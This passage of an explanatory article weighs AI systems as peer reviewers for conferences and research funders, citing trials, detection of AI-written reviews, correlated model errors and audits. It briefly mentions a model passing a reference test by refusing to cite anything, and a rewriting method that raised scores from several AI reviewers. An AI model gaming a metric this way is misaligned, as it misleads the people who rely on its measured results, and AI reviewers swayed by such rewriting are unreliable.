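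Baumann and colleagues report that survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising points that nobody had considered. Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. The survey was optional, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. It measured respondents' opinions of the reviews, not whether the conference accepted better papers.

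In 2025, ICLR used AI to comment on reviews rather than papers. In a randomised trial covering more than 20,000 reviews, 27% of reviewers who received the AI feedback updated their reviews. Reviewers still decide the scores, so the risk of shared error is smaller, although feedback from the same system could make reviews more alike.

By the following year, many ICLR reviewers were using AI for the review itself. Baumann and colleagues used labels from a commercial detector, which classed 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews for the 2026 conference (21%) as written by AI. If those reviews were spread at random and each paper had four reviews, about one paper in five would have had two or more AI reviews, which would have looked like independent opinions to the people weighing them.

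Bans have not prevented this elsewhere. In 2026 ICML, a third large conference, let reviewers choose between a policy that allowed some AI use and one that allowed none. Its organisers used hidden marks in the submitted files to detect violations, and found that about 1% of all reviews broke the no-AI policy their reviewers had agreed to follow. The organisers rejected 497 papers as a result. The marks would have caught only reviewers who gave the file to a model, so the real number of violations was probably higher.

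Agents4Science, a 2025 conference hosted by Stanford, used AI as both author and reviewer, and is the closest thing yet to AI judging AI's research from start to finish. Three AI systems produced 830 reviews of 315 papers, according to *Can AI Replace Human Paper Reviewers?* (2026), an independent analysis. Baumann and colleagues report that the AI reviewers' scores at the conference had an average correlation of 0.48 with one another, almost the same as in their own test.

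Better evidence should come from NeurIPS 2026, which is randomly assigning reviewers to work without AI, use a language model freely, or use a structured form of AI help. Senior reviewers will then assess the reviews without knowing which group wrote them. The experiment can test whether AI assistance improves reviews, but not whether an AI reviewer would choose papers well on its own, because every group uses human reviewers.

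### When nobody needs to judge

Some parts of a review are easy to check. If a model reports that a cited paper does not exist, a person can verify this in a minute. Baumann and colleagues would allow AI to help with such tasks, because a wrong answer does little harm when checking is quick. They are less willing to use it to find errors in proofs or statistics, where tools have raised false alarms up to 35% of the time and a busy reviewer may not have time to check each reported error.

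Kim, Yoon and colleagues found AI reviewers most useful on slow, checkable work. The models caught bugs in the source code submitted with papers and places where the code did not match the text. One scientist in the study admitted to not regularly reading the code because it would take too long. A funder could use AI in the same way to check whether the code behind an applicant's early results runs and does what the proposal claims.

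AI research produces more of these checkable results than most fields do, and this matters more as AI systems begin to do the research. In August 2026 Anthropic described automated researchers whose work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, was scored on a measurable outcome. Anyone can check such a result by rerunning the measurement, without relying on the write-up.

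Open-ended research has no such score. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported on AI agents that tackled the research questions of unpublished NeurIPS papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are few, and authors may be hard to please about their own questions. Still, the result fits the idea that an agent can finish every step of a project without producing something specialists value. An AI reviewer that shared the agents' assumptions might well have missed the problem.

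Some AI proposals promise results that a funder can check directly. For example, a proposal might promise to halve the rate at which a model invents references, measured on a fixed set of questions. The funder could offer a prize for that result and let applicants choose the method. It could also have an AI agent run a small version of the experiment first, which may soon be cheaper than finding three reviewers. Reviewers, whether people or models, matter much less for proposals like this.

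Another proposal is to study why models invent references, and whether people would trust models too much if they did it less often. The funder cannot score this work with a number, before or after the money is spent. It cannot score the choice of what to measure that way either. A model could pass the test on references by refusing to cite anything, and someone has to notice that this is not what the funder wanted. Funders that rely on measurable outcomes to avoid weak judgment could end up supporting little research on questions that have no measure yet, which would be another form of conservatism.

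### What can be tested in a model but not in a panel

Defenders of AI reviewers usually start with speed. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer*, Zou, a researcher there, describes AI as a "rapid, always-available critic" that is quite good at finding gaps in a draft, at a time when human reviewers have too much to read. King imagines a review process that takes a week and a half. He also thinks AI reviews are more candid, because human reviewers, authors and editors try not to offend one another.

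A better argument for AI reviewers is that a funder can test them in ways no panel would tolerate, by planting errors in proposals and counting how many they find. The AAAI organisers did this with published papers, and their system caught significantly more of the planted errors than the underlying model did alone. Testing also showed that the small model reviewing damaged grant proposals did badly.

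A funder can also have a model score the same proposal 100 times, or change only the applicant's university and see whether the score changes. These tests are hard to run on a human reviewer, who remembers the first version. Boudreau and colleagues needed 142 scientists to detect the penalty for novelty at one medical school. If AAAI's system could write almost 23,000 reviews in a day, a funder could repeat the scoring part of that experiment with a model before every call.

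Researchers can partly automate the checking of reviews. Kim, Yoon and colleagues turned their experts' ratings into a benchmark of 78 papers, on which AI judges agree with the experts about as often as the experts agree with one another. The three newest models they highlight, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, scored between 41% and 51% on a measure that combines the share of their criticisms that were good with the share of the best human criticisms they also made. GPT-5.4 was the most extreme case, as about 94% of its criticisms were good but it found only 27% of the good points that people had raised. A funder could use it to confirm problems but not to conclude that a proposal has none.

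Baumann and colleagues object that human errors are spread over many people and partly cancel out, while an AI reviewer's errors are the same everywhere. Learning how to please one human reviewer doesn't help an applicant with the next, but one rewriting method raised scores from several AI models.

The defenders reasonably reply that an error that is the same everywhere is easier to find, and that fixing it once fixes it in every later review. Training has done little to make human reviewers more consistent, whereas a funder can change a model's instructions and measure the effect the same afternoon. Whether the defenders are right depends less on the models than on whether funders do this testing. CRANE's call shows that a funder can adopt an AI reviewer first and answer questions about it afterwards.

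Testing also has limits, even for a diligent funder. An audit finds only the biases that somebody thought to look for, and it no longer applies once the developer replaces the model. If the auditors use AI judges to save time, the judges may share the reviewer's biases, just as GPT-5.5 never preferred a human review. No audit can establish whether novel proposals deserved the low scores a model gave them, because rejected projects seldom produce results.
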